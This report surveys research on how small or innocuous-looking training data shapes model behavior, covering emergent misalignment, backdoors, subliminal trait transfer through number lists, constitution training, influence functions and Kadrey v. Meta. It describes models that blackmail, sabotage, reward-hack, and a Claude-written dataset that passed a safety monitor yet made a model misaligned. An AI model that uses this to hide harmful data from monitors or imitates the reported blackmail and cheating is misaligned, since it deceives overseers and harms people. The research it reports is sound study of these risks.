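Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to the characters, including villains, that a model learns to imitate in pre-training. In their account, training on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them, so the model also picks up those characters' other habits. The researchers tested this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into distinct patterns. One pattern, which responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave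 better.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that adding a penalty during training can make a model learn only the narrow lesson, such as writing insecure code. But general misalignment fits the training data better and is more robust to small disturbances, which would explain why ordinary training tends to produce it.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuned models gave the most evil answers to the test prompts closest to the training data. They measured closeness before fine-tuning, by comparing the model's internal activity on each of 822 test prompts with its activity on the training data. The rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that had simply been told to play an evil character showed no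 such pattern. Li, Dai and colleagues reject the idea that fine-tuning switches the model to an evil character. Changes to the format of the data, such as rewriting bad advice as computer code with the same content, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

The subject of the training data is a fairly weak guide to how misalignment spreads. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmful answers in three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advising, tutoring, critiquing and summarizing). Misalignment spread more readily to a new subject than to a new task. A training data summary that lists only "medical text" omits the task and the quality of the answers, which seem to matter more.

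### What clean data removes and what it hides

Developers rarely train on bad answers alone. When Wang and colleagues mixed in correct answers and kept the total at 6,000 examples, even mild misalignment appeared only once 25% of the health answers were bad, or 75% of the code was insecure. Both shares are far higher than those needed in the backdoor experiments, though here too the number of bad examples rose with their share.

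Small amounts of good data also reversed the damage. About 120 examples of secure code cut the misalignment score of a model trained on insecure code to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice cut it to 0.5%. Askin and colleagues found that good examples from almost any subject and task restored normal behavior.

Dubiński and colleagues found that even a small share of bad data can cause misalignment that the usual test questions miss. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. When the researchers asked the same questions but told the model to format its answer as a Python string, 22.3% of answers were misaligned with only 20% insecure code in the mixture, and some misalignment remained at 5%.

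After later training on 10,000 examples of good conversation, models could likewise pass the standard test and still misbehave when prompts resembled the code data. The educational control data was also less harmless than it first appeared, because GPT-4.1 trained on it became misaligned when a prompt mentioned an educational purpose.

The trigger can be an ordinary topic. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was harmless recipes without fish. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

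The insecure code in these mixtures has almost no measured influence when the model is tested on the standard questions, but a great deal when the same questions are in Python format. A developer could truthfully report either result, which complicates any rule based on influence.

The measurements are also rough. The original test had only eight questions. *Open problems in emergent misalignment* warns that tiny changes to the questions can greatly alter the measured effect, and that models fine-tuned the same way differ by chance. AI judges usually grade the answers, and when Li and colleagues checked the judges' scores, the correlation with human scores was only about 0.6.

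### Whether reading the data is enough

If a dataset's size is such a poor guide to its effect on a model, developers could publish the data itself and let outsiders read it. *Alignment Forecasting*, by Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), tests how much a reader could predict from training data. The researchers fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and flattery, before and after. They then gave AI forecasters 100 training examples and a description of the model, and asked them whether a particular behavior would get significantly worse.

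GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0% on a test set in which half the cases had gone wrong, so both performed at about chance. A more elaborate system reached 69.7%. It had an AI auditor investigate the whole dataset, then combined the auditor's ratings with how often each kind of failure had occurred in earlier runs and how the model behaved before training.

Chen and colleagues suggest that such forecasts could be useful under rules that make developers publish training data but not the model's parameters. For now, a reader with the complete dataset and the best of these tools would still be wrong about 30% of the time. The study covers only fine-tuning and measures behavior with multiple-choice questions, which may not match how a model acts in conversation. Training had also caused harm in only about 22% of the test cases before the researchers balanced the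 set.

A developer's own screening can also miss harmful data. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers report that Claude, given enough attempts, wrote data that passed a monitor similar to those the company uses and still made a small research model misaligned. The experiment doesn't show that such data is common, because Claude could practice against the monitor, which is only one of Anthropic's defenses.

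### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Clarke and colleagues' German-speaking backdoor relied on subliminal learning, in which the training data contains nothing a reader would object to. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the rest. In one of the stronger runs, where the animal was the wolf, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

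Harmful traits can pass in the same way. In the original study, as Askin and colleagues describe it, students trained on numbers, code or written reasoning from a misaligned teacher became misaligned. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) write in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that standard checks of the data would not catch the signal, but they found some promise in examining how the data would change the student's parameters.

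No one would suspect a problem from the size or content of the number lists, but they might if they knew which teacher model generated them. The EU template's question about which model generated synthetic data is therefore one of its few questions that bear directly on how data influences model behavior.

However, a teacher model's name doesn't disclose the instructions it was given. In the wolf experiment, the accurate entry would be "Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct", an ordinary public model, with no indication that the researchers had told it to love wolves. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), the strength of the teacher's preference explained 73.8% of the variation in how strongly students ranked on the trait. Outsiders can test a public model for unwanted traits, but they cannot test a private version of it or reconstruct instructions the developer has not published.

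The teacher's name is most informative if the reader also knows which model the student started from. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not transfer between the Qwen and OLMo families in either direction. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), letter-counting skill passed between copies of one Qwen model but not to a model from Nvidia's Nemotron family.

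Traits can sometimes pass between model families. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) used a million number lists from a cat-loving Qwen model, a hundred times as many as Nief and colleagues used. A Qwen student then named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. A student from Meta's Llama family did so in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training. The paper also cites evidence that traits pass between families more easily through ordinary language than through numbers.

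Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust. They used LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of adjusting all of a model's parameters. The effect was strongest with an add-on of moderate size and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. When they removed Qwen's default system prompt during testing, mentions of wolves fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. A developer that trains all the parameters and varies its prompts may see little of the effect.

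Other ways of learning from a teacher model could be harder to disclose. Askin and colleagues tested a method in which the student writes all the text and the teacher only scores how likely it would have been to choose each token. The student still picked up the teacher's misalignment, and more strongly than when it trained on the teacher's writing. They then varied the text while keeping the same teacher, and found that the text affected how much misalignment the student picked up, while the teacher determined which subjects and tasks showed it most. Since such a teacher generates no data, a developer could argue that the EU form does not require naming it.

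### Documents about how AIs behave

Fine-tuning comes late in training, so little other data follows to dilute the effect of a small dataset. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested small additions to pre-training itself. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of higher-quality data in a stage called midtraining. For some models, they added synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, in formats such as news articles, research papers and science fiction. These documents made up about 1% of the training data.

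The researchers then asked the models questions that each described a situation, such as an AI designing its own successor, and offered one aligned and one misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. Another 1,503 questions tested whether the effect carried over to situations the documents did not cover.

| Change to the training data | Misaligned choices, covered situations | Misaligned choices, other situations |
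|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| Removed text about AI, about 9% of the data | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about misbehaving AIs, about 1% | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AIs, about 1% | 9% | 6% |

In one experiment, removing about 9% of the data lowered misaligned choices by 14 percentage points in the covered situations, while adding 1% lowered them by 36 points. An outsider who read that a corpus contained some news and fiction about AI would have little reason to expect the smaller change to have the larger effect.

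Documents about misbehaving AIs had a much weaker effect. They raised misaligned choices by 6 points in the situations they covered and not at all in others. After post-training, the model trained on these documents was less misaligned than the one trained without them.

The benefit of the good examples lasted better. After identical post-training, and when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained without them. But the post-training did not target the risks in the test or include the reinforcement learning now common at large developers. The researchers also trained each model only once. A choice between two written options is weak evidence of what a more capable model would do over a long task.

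Timing made the volume figures even less informative. Tice and colleagues also trained a model that saw 500 million synthetic tokens only at the very end, before post-training, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary data. They were about 0.09% of all the tokens before post-training, but half of those in that final stage. After post-training, this model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model that had seen about ten times as many synthetic documents throughout.

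### Constitutions and stories

Anthropic uses similar methods on its commercial models. It trains Claude on a constitution that describes the values and behavior the company wants. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says the document's content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with documents about the constitution, stories about admirable AIs, and example conversations. Anthropic says it has applied these techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

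The tests put the model in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such actions in 22% of cases. The researchers fine-tuned it on several kinds of conversation:

| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions afterward |
|---|---|---|
| An AI resists temptations similar to those in the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better explanations of its ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
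| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice dataset did as well as one 28 times its size, although the user, rather than the AI, faces the dilemma in its conversations. Its quality depended heavily on a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to follow the constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate was 19%. The versions with and without it would look nearly identical in a summary that gave only their size, subject and generating model.

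Training on 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that follow the constitution also significantly reduced misaligned actions, although the stories were not about blackmail or the other test situations. A larger mixture of stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning aimed at making the model harmless.

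Kutasov and colleagues caution that they tested a limited set of situations and that other developers may get different results. The token counts come from experiments, so they do not show how much of this material went into any released model.

Tice and colleagues found that their documents did not prevent later emergent misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that training on synthetic documents also does not prevent the emergent misalignment that follows from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a task's scoring instead of doing the task.

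A small set of documents can help make a model misaligned. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025* describes an Anthropic experiment in which 1% of a training set consisted of documents about ways to cheat on coding tests. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where the cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it became more misaligned on every alignment evaluation and attempted sabotage. The documents' influence depended on this later training, so nobody could have measured it fully when the documents were added.

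The invented corpus contains 50 million tokens of documents about AI behavior. This is within the range of Anthropic's experiments but only a tenth of the smallest amount Tice and colleagues used. No experiment here shows that so few tokens would affect a model's dispositions if they were spread through pre-training. If the developer instead put the same documents in a final stage of 1 billion tokens, they would make up 5% of that stage. The EU form combines all stages, so a reader could not tell which the developer had done.

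## What books, code and small curated sets add to ability

Researchers measure what a kind of data adds to a model's abilities by comparing scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Some sources contribute thousands of times more to a score than their share of the training tokens would predict, and others much less, depending largely on how closely the test matches the data. If contributions were proportional, a source that supplied 5% of the tokens would account for about 5% of the score.

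### A little mathematics late in training

Developers tend to save their best data for midtraining. This stage is also convenient for experiments because researchers can start many short runs from the same nearly finished model. For *KletterMix* (2026), a collection of German text, researchers planned five runs from one version of Ai2's Olmo 3, varying only the collection's share of the mixture. Each run was limited to 12 billion tokens and used one machine with eight GPUs, while Olmo 3 had already processed nearly 6 trillion tokens.

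*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes even shorter runs that Ai2 used to choose math data for its previous model. Ai2 took a 7-billion-parameter model pre-trained on about 4 trillion tokens and trained it further on about 200 million tokens of math, mixed with web text. Its score on a set of grade-school word problems rose from 28.5 to 63.5 when math made up 35% of the mixture, and to 61.0 when it made up 10%. The math was about 0.005% of all the text the model had processed. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, hardly moved.

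The 10% mixture contained the same math with almost five times as much web text, yet it scored only 2.5 points lower. As in the backdoor experiments, the amount of special data mattered more than its share. Sampling weight also had some effect, since two copies of the math raised the score from 63.5 to 66.0 and four copies gave 65.0. But the math data included the official practice questions for the benchmark from which Ai2 drew the word problems, so part of the gain probably reflects familiarity with that kind of question.

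Format mattered as much as subject. TinyGSM, one of the candidate datasets, contains word problems with answers written as code. Training on it lowered the score slightly, to 25.0. When Ai2 had another model rewrite the material in ordinary language, the score rose to 65.5. Ai2 notes that only about 2% of the pre-training data was code, which may explain why the model learned so little from the original version. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports 83 billion tokens from the main code source in a corpus of about 3.9 trillion, which is consistent with Ai2's figure.

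*Olmo 3* (2025) gives the full recipe for the newer model's midtraining mixture of 100 billion tokens. A synthetic math set called CraneMath makes up 5.6% of it, code with gaps for the model to fill in makes up 10%, and synthetic math reasoning exercises make up 0.38%. These are about 0.09%, 0.17% and 0.006% of the whole training run. Even if the entire mixture were one public dataset, it would be less than 2% of the total, and the EU template would not require a developer that used it with 6 trillion tokens of other public text to name it.

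### Better text at the same volume

*AQL-Lite* (2026) compares different versions of Arabic web text at the same volume. The researchers further trained an existing model on 1 billion tokens of raw, partly cleaned or fully curated text. The raw text had no effect, with an average score of 66.80 on four Arabic benchmarks, compared with 66.91 before training. Removing badly formatted and low-quality pages raised the average by 0.65 points over the raw text. Full curation, which also removed duplicates, selected for standard Arabic and used a model to filter the pages, raised it by 3.51 points.

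Most of that gain came from one benchmark, AlGhafa, where the score rose by 10.52 points. Scores on the other three rose by an average of 1.17 points. A billion tokens of Arabic web text can therefore add nothing or several points, depending on the filtering and the test, and a summary that gave only the text's size and language would not show which.

### Code

Many developers believe that training on code improves a model's reasoning in ordinary language. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2024) tested this in *To Code, or Not To Code?* with models of 470 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Their best recipe started with half code and half text, then switched to mostly text. Relative to the scores of models trained on text alone, adding code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% and world knowledge by up to 4.2%. Performance on coding tasks rose about twelvefold.

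Adding code to training data can improve some abilities and weaken others. In an experiment that varied the share of code from zero to 100%, reasoning peaked at about a quarter code, and world knowledge declined as code displaced text. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) found a similar trade-off. More code helped with mathematics and with turning sentences into structured formulas, but it could hurt performance on questions about grammar, word forms and facts about the world.

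### Taking out books and news

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) removed one kind of text at a time from the Pile, an open corpus, and trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the rest. Removing web pages or books hurt question answering most. Books made up about 15% of the Pile, slightly less than medical papers and abstracts, yet removing the medical text did less harm on average. Volume was therefore only a rough guide to influence here.

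Most of those books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that is no longer officially available. *Stacked from One* (2026) reports that models trained further without Books3 were worse at predicting long texts, including scientific papers and old books. The researchers suggest the reason is that professional writing is more orderly and less noisy than other text, but they did not test this. Better prediction doesn't guarantee higher scores on tests of ability.

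In late 2023, organizations representing Norwegian publishers and authors asked the government for compensation if developers trained on their material. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024), a study in which the National Library of Norway took part, compared Norwegian models of up to 7 billion parameters trained with and without that material. Adding books and newspapers tended to improve performance across a range of tasks. Fiction on its own seemed to make the models worse, so a payment scheme based strictly on influence might give novelists nothing.

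Models can also perform nearly as well without some protected text, as Fan and colleagues found when they removed news publishers from the training data. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text and trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it. The models performed about as well as Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta had trained on unlicensed text with similar computing budgets. This suggests that other text can replace much of what copyrighted books contribute. It does not show that those books contribute nothing, since the Common Pile includes public-domain books.

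### Comparing gain with share

One way to test whether influence is out of proportion is to divide the share of the score that depends on a source by the source's share of the data:

$$R = \frac{(s_{\text{with}} - s_{\text{without}})/s_{\text{with}}}{\text{share of the data}}.$$

An $R$ of 1 means that influence is proportional to volume. The values below are rough, and the share for code is an estimate for the whole recipe.

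| Data | Share | Test | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math in OLMo 2's short run | 0.005% | Grade-school word problems | About 10,000 |
| Code, Aryabumi and colleagues | About 30% | Coding | About 3 |
| Code, Aryabumi and colleagues | About 30% | Reasoning in ordinary language | About 0.25 |
| News publishers, Fan and colleagues | 4% | Ten general tests | About 0.1 |

The values above 1 come from tests that closely match the data. On broader tests, the same code and the news articles had less influence than their volume would suggest. The value for math is high partly because the model was trained on the math last, after training on 4 trillion tokens had enabled it to read the questions. $R$ also depends on how a test is scored, since a model can get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing, but no reasonable correction would bring a value of 10,000 close to 1.

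### Kadrey v. Meta

Thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman and Junot Díaz, sued Meta in 2023 for training its Llama models on their books without permission. One point in dispute was the value of a book as training data. Meta argued that authors could not have lost licensing income because a market for licensing books as training data was unlikely to form. Its lawyers wrote in Meta's *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) that any individual book makes an "infinitesimally small and negligible contribution to model performance".

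One of Meta's expert witnesses said that a single book changed model performance on standard benchmarks by less than 0.06%, "a meaningless change no different from noise". Vincent, a computer scientist at Simon Fraser University, quotes this from press coverage of the case.

Meta's internal documents show that it also tested books as a collection. In October 2022 it downloaded LibGen, a large library of pirated books, to find out whether books were worth licensing. *Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) quotes an internal assessment of the fiction from that December, which described the upside as "negligible" and the legal limitations as significant. Several months later, Meta decided to train on LibGen after all.

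Meta also ran ablations, replacing part of Llama's training data with LibGen books and retraining the model, according to dev.ua. One experiment used fiction and science and technology books, and another used only fiction. Llama's benchmark scores improved notably in both. Meta's two findings on fiction therefore conflict, and neither matches the losses in the Norwegian study. The effect of fiction may depend on what it replaces and which tests researchers use.

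One Meta employee wrote that the "best resources we can think of are definitely books", and the company's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licenses, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025). Books are especially useful for teaching a model to keep track of long passages because they are "long but consistent", as one of Meta's experts put it.

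Books were also a small part of the data, at about 1.8% of the Llama 1 corpus by file size. Their sampling weight was higher, at 4.5% according to Meta's paper, because Meta trained on them more than twice on average. A developer could leave a collection that small unnamed under the EU's 3% rule. Meta stopped naming its data sources after Llama 1, and the authors' filing quotes an internal document on secrecy about pirated books: "in no case would we disclose publicly that we had trained on libgen".

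The authors answered the argument about single books by pointing out that publishers can license many books together. Meta replied that publishers usually don't hold the necessary rights, so a developer would have to negotiate with hundreds of thousands of authors.

In ruling for Meta in June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria found plenty of evidence that training on books substantially improves a language model's creativity and its ability to write long texts. He did not decide whether a market for licensing books as training data existed, because he held that authors are not entitled to license fees for a use as transformative as training a language model. He stressed that the ruling applied only to the thirteen authors who sued, who had presented no real evidence that AI-written books would reduce sales of their own. He expected other authors to win if they could prove such losses.

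### Why one book counts for almost nothing

Meta's expert and Meta's engineers could both be right. The expert's figure shows that one book's effect is smaller than the noise in the measurement, which could be true of every book in a very valuable collection. If each of 200,000 books improved performance by 0.00006%, a thousandth of the expert's 0.06% limit, nobody could detect the effect of removing one. If the effects added up, however, the whole collection would improve performance by 12%.

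Effects usually do not add up so neatly, because books overlap. Thousands of novels teach a model how dialogue works, and losing one of them leaves all the others. Suppose, purely for illustration, that $n$ books raise a benchmark score by

$$V(n) = \frac{5n}{n + 20{,}000}$$

points. Then 200,000 books raise it by about 4.5 points. Removing one book lowers the score by 0.000002 points, and adding up 200,000 such losses gives only 0.4 points. More than nine-tenths of the collection's value would be missing from a list of what each book contributes on its own.

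Larger pieces have the same problem. Under this formula, removing half the books lowers performance by about 0.4 points, because the other half still supplies most of the benefit. With an influence cutoff of 1 point, a developer that got all its books from one source would have to disclose that source, while a developer that got the same books in equal halves from two sources would not have to disclose either, although the models would be identical.

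By contrast, the volume shares of two halves of a dataset always add up to the share of the whole. The European Commission can forbid developers to split a dataset, which stops them from evading its size cutoff. A rule based on influence would also have to specify which separate datasets count as one group. A cutoff applied to each work would exclude almost every book, while a cutoff applied to books as a category would include them but reveal no titles or suppliers.

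Vincent argues that no purely technical method can choose the right group to value. For lawsuits and markets, he thinks the choice depends on how well the people who created the data can organize and bargain together. The 0.06% figure is relevant only if each author bargains alone, while a coalition of everyone who produced training data could claim credit for all of a model's performance. He favors calculating values for groups in between, such as industries, companies and interest groups. Those groups suit bargaining, but a researcher explaining a model's ability to write long stories might need to group books by length or genre.

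A single book can still have a noticeable effect on questions about that book. Sag's *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* criticizes a study of 12,916 books that had models fill in names missing from passages. The models did better on books in Books3 than on books outside it, especially on less popular titles. A model can learn about a famous novel from reviews and summaries elsewhere on the web, but there are fewer of these for an obscure one. Sag objects that filling in names measures memorization, which is not the kind of performance people should care about. This is a strong objection to using the result to price books, but it also means that a book with no measurable influence on general benchmarks could exceed an influence cutoff if the test were about its characters.

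### Bringing out an ability or adding one

Small datasets produce their most striking gains in fine-tuning. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen questions and answers, about 750,000 tokens in total, or one token for every 1.9 million used in pre-training. Human judges rated the model's answers as equal to or better than those of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, 43% of the time. In a smaller model, doubling the number of examples did not improve the answers.

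Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which style and format to use. If so, the 1,000 fine-tuning examples bring out abilities the model had already learned from trillions of pre-training tokens.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) obtained a similar result for mathematical reasoning in *s1*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 hard questions with step-by-step solutions from a Google model. The fine-tuned model solved 15 of the 30 problems in a 2024 competition for American high school students, up from 8 before fine-tuning. It solved 17 when the researchers also made it think for longer before answering.

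Training on all 59,000 candidate examples gave 16 correct answers, only one more than training on the selected 1,000. Training on a random 1,000 gave 11. With so few problems, a difference of one or two could be luck, but the pattern fits the idea that the model had already learned most of the required mathematics from a corpus of about 18 trillion tokens with a great deal of math and code.

Language training shows a similar split between what pre-training and fine-tuning add. *Towards Open Foundation Language Model and Corpus for Macedonian* (2025) reports that further pre-training on Macedonian text raised the average score of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from 0.47 to 0.52, with the largest gains mostly on tests of factual recall. Fine-tuning the model to follow instructions then added another 0.02. In the researchers' view, fine-tuning helped with phrasing and task format but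 contributed little new capability.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) dispute that fine-tuning is so superficial. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, they found that scores on math, coding and multi-step reasoning kept rising as they added fine-tuning examples. A handful of examples was enough to set a model's style, but not to reach its best math score. People comparing answers, as they did in *LIMA*, may reward style without noticing that the reasoning has not improved.

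Researchers can look for a hidden ability by letting the original model try a problem many times. If it has a probability $p$ of solving the problem on each independent try, its chance of succeeding at least once in $k$ tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A model that solves a problem on only 2% of tries would almost certainly solve it at least once in 256 tries. If training then raises its first-try success rate to 80%, the training has made an existing ability far more reliable. If the original model never succeeds in thousands of tries, it is more plausible that training created a new ability.

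Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this test in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on the first try, but with enough tries the original models solved more problems. Training on solutions from a stronger model did expand the range of problems a model could solve. Since the *s1* examples were solutions of that kind, they may have added some ability as well as bringing out what the model already had. *ProRL* (2025), from researchers at Nvidia, found that much longer reinforcement learning let a model solve problems that the original model failed on every try. Results from short training runs therefore may not apply to the far longer ones that large developers now use.

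A second test is to remove the useful information from the training and see whether the gain remains. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen math model using reinforcement learning with random rewards. Its score on 500 math problems still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards depended on correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so most of the improvement must have come from something the model had already learned. Random rewards did not work with Llama or OLMo models, whose pre-training was different.

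The most direct test would be to pre-train one model with mathematics and one without, then fine-tune each on the same 1,000 examples. If only the first model improved, the examples would depend on an ability learned in pre-training. If both improved equally, the ability would have come from the examples. This test would mean paying for two pre-training runs at the scale of the *s1* model.

The first outcome would raise the same problem for a developer disclosing by influence as the German-speaking backdoor, which needed both the poisoned and the clean lists. Suppose the model solves 15 problems with the 1,000 examples, 8 without them, and none if pre-training contained no mathematics. Removing the examples reduces the number of correct answers by 7, and removing the mathematics from pre-training reduces it by 15. The two reductions add up to 22, which is more than the 15 problems the model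 solved.

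## Estimating influence with data attribution

Most of the results so far come from training one model with some data and another without it. A developer with thousands of sources can't train thousands of large models, so in practice it has to estimate influence with less compute. Data attribution methods estimate the results of those training runs, usually from a single existing model.

Every attribution method needs a chosen output $f(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The output could be the probability of "Paris" after "The capital of France is", or the average probability of refusing a set of dangerous requests. The method estimates the influence of a training example $z$, which is the value of $f$ for the original model minus its value if the developer removed $z$ and trained again.

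In *A Survey of Data Attribution*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe several families of methods. Some train many models on different subsets of the data, or average an example's effect over many combinations of other examples, as Shapley values do. The methods that researchers have scaled up furthest start from a formula called the influence function.

### The influence function

The formula comes from the statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. Suppose training finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimize the average loss over $n$ examples, where the loss $L(z,\theta)$ measures how badly the model predicts example $z$. If one example $z$ gets a little extra weight $\varepsilon$, the best parameters shift to minimize

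$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i,\theta) + \varepsilon\, L(z,\theta).$$

At a minimum, the gradient (the list of slopes, one for each parameter, written $\nabla$) is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\varepsilon$, at $\varepsilon = 0$, gives

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla L(z,\hat\theta) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

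$H$ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Removing $z$ takes away its share of the average, which means setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$. Multiplying by the slope of the output then gives the estimate:

$$f(\hat\theta_{-z}) - f(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Here $\hat\theta_{-z}$ denotes the parameters after training without $z$. On the right, $\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$ points in the direction that makes $z$ harder to predict, which is roughly the direction the parameters move when $z$ is removed. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ turns that direction into a parameter change, which is larger where the loss curves gently and smaller where it curves sharply. Multiplying by $\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top}$ converts the parameter change into a change in the output.

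The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 makes a small enough example to check by hand. Let the model be a single number $\theta$ with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(z-\theta)^2$. Training then produces the mean, $\hat\theta = 4$, and the output is $\theta$ itself. For $z = 10$, the gradient of the loss is $4 - 10 = -6$, while $H$ and $\nabla f$ are both 1, so the estimated change is

$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times 1 \times 1 \times (-6) = -1.5.$$

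The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the true change is −2.

The estimate is too small because it extends the slope at 10's full weight in a straight line. As 10 loses weight, the other three numbers make up more of the total weight, so each further reduction moves the mean by more. The formula divides −6 by four, the original count, but dividing by three, the number that remain, gives the actual change. With a million examples, the difference would be negligible.

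The error can be serious for groups of examples at any scale. The formula adds the estimates for separate examples, so it predicts that removing both 3 and 10 changes the mean by 0.25 − 1.5 = −1.25. The true change is −2.5, twice as much. Overlapping sources can widen the gap further, as with the 200,000 books in the earlier illustration.

### Making the calculation affordable

A model with 8 billion parameters has a Hessian with 64 quintillion entries, and each training document has its own gradient of 8 billion numbers. No one can store the full Hessian or the full gradients of every document in a corpus.

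Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, dealt with the Hessian through an approximation called EK-FAC:

1. They replaced the Hessian with a related matrix that never curves downward, and added a small constant $\lambda$, known as damping, so that an inverse always exists.
2. They treated the layers of the network as independent, which splits one enormous matrix into a separate matrix for each layer.
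3. They approximated each layer's matrix as a product of two much smaller ones, one describing the layer's inputs and the other describing the gradients at its outputs.
4. They corrected the scale of the result along each of its main directions.

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the approximation replaces a trillion entries with about 3 million. Fitting it takes a lot of compute, but the same fit can be reused for every later query.

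Computing a gradient for every sequence in a pre-training corpus takes about as much compute as pre-training itself, and Grosse and colleagues would have had to repeat it for each query. They tried two ways to avoid this. The first was to search only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query, which misses documents that are related in meaning but not in wording. The second was to compress the gradients of many queries so that they could share a single pass over unfiltered data. With the second method, they scanned at least 10 million sequences, or about 5 billion tokens, for models of up to 52 billion parameters. They analyzed only the MLP layers, which hold most of each network's parameters.

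TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, compresses the documents' gradients as well. It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to produce a much shorter list of numbers, and these lists roughly preserve how similar the gradients are. It then estimates the curvature from the short lists and can average the results over several trained models.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, built on this idea to search a complete pre-training corpus. Their method, TrackStar, processes each document as follows:

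1. It computes the gradient of the document's loss, summed over all its tokens.
2. It divides each entry by that entry's typical size, so that a few unusual parameters do not dominate.
3. It randomly projects the result down to 65,536 numbers.
4. It corrects for curvature, using the queries as well as the training data. This plays down whatever the queries have in common, such as the wording of a question template.
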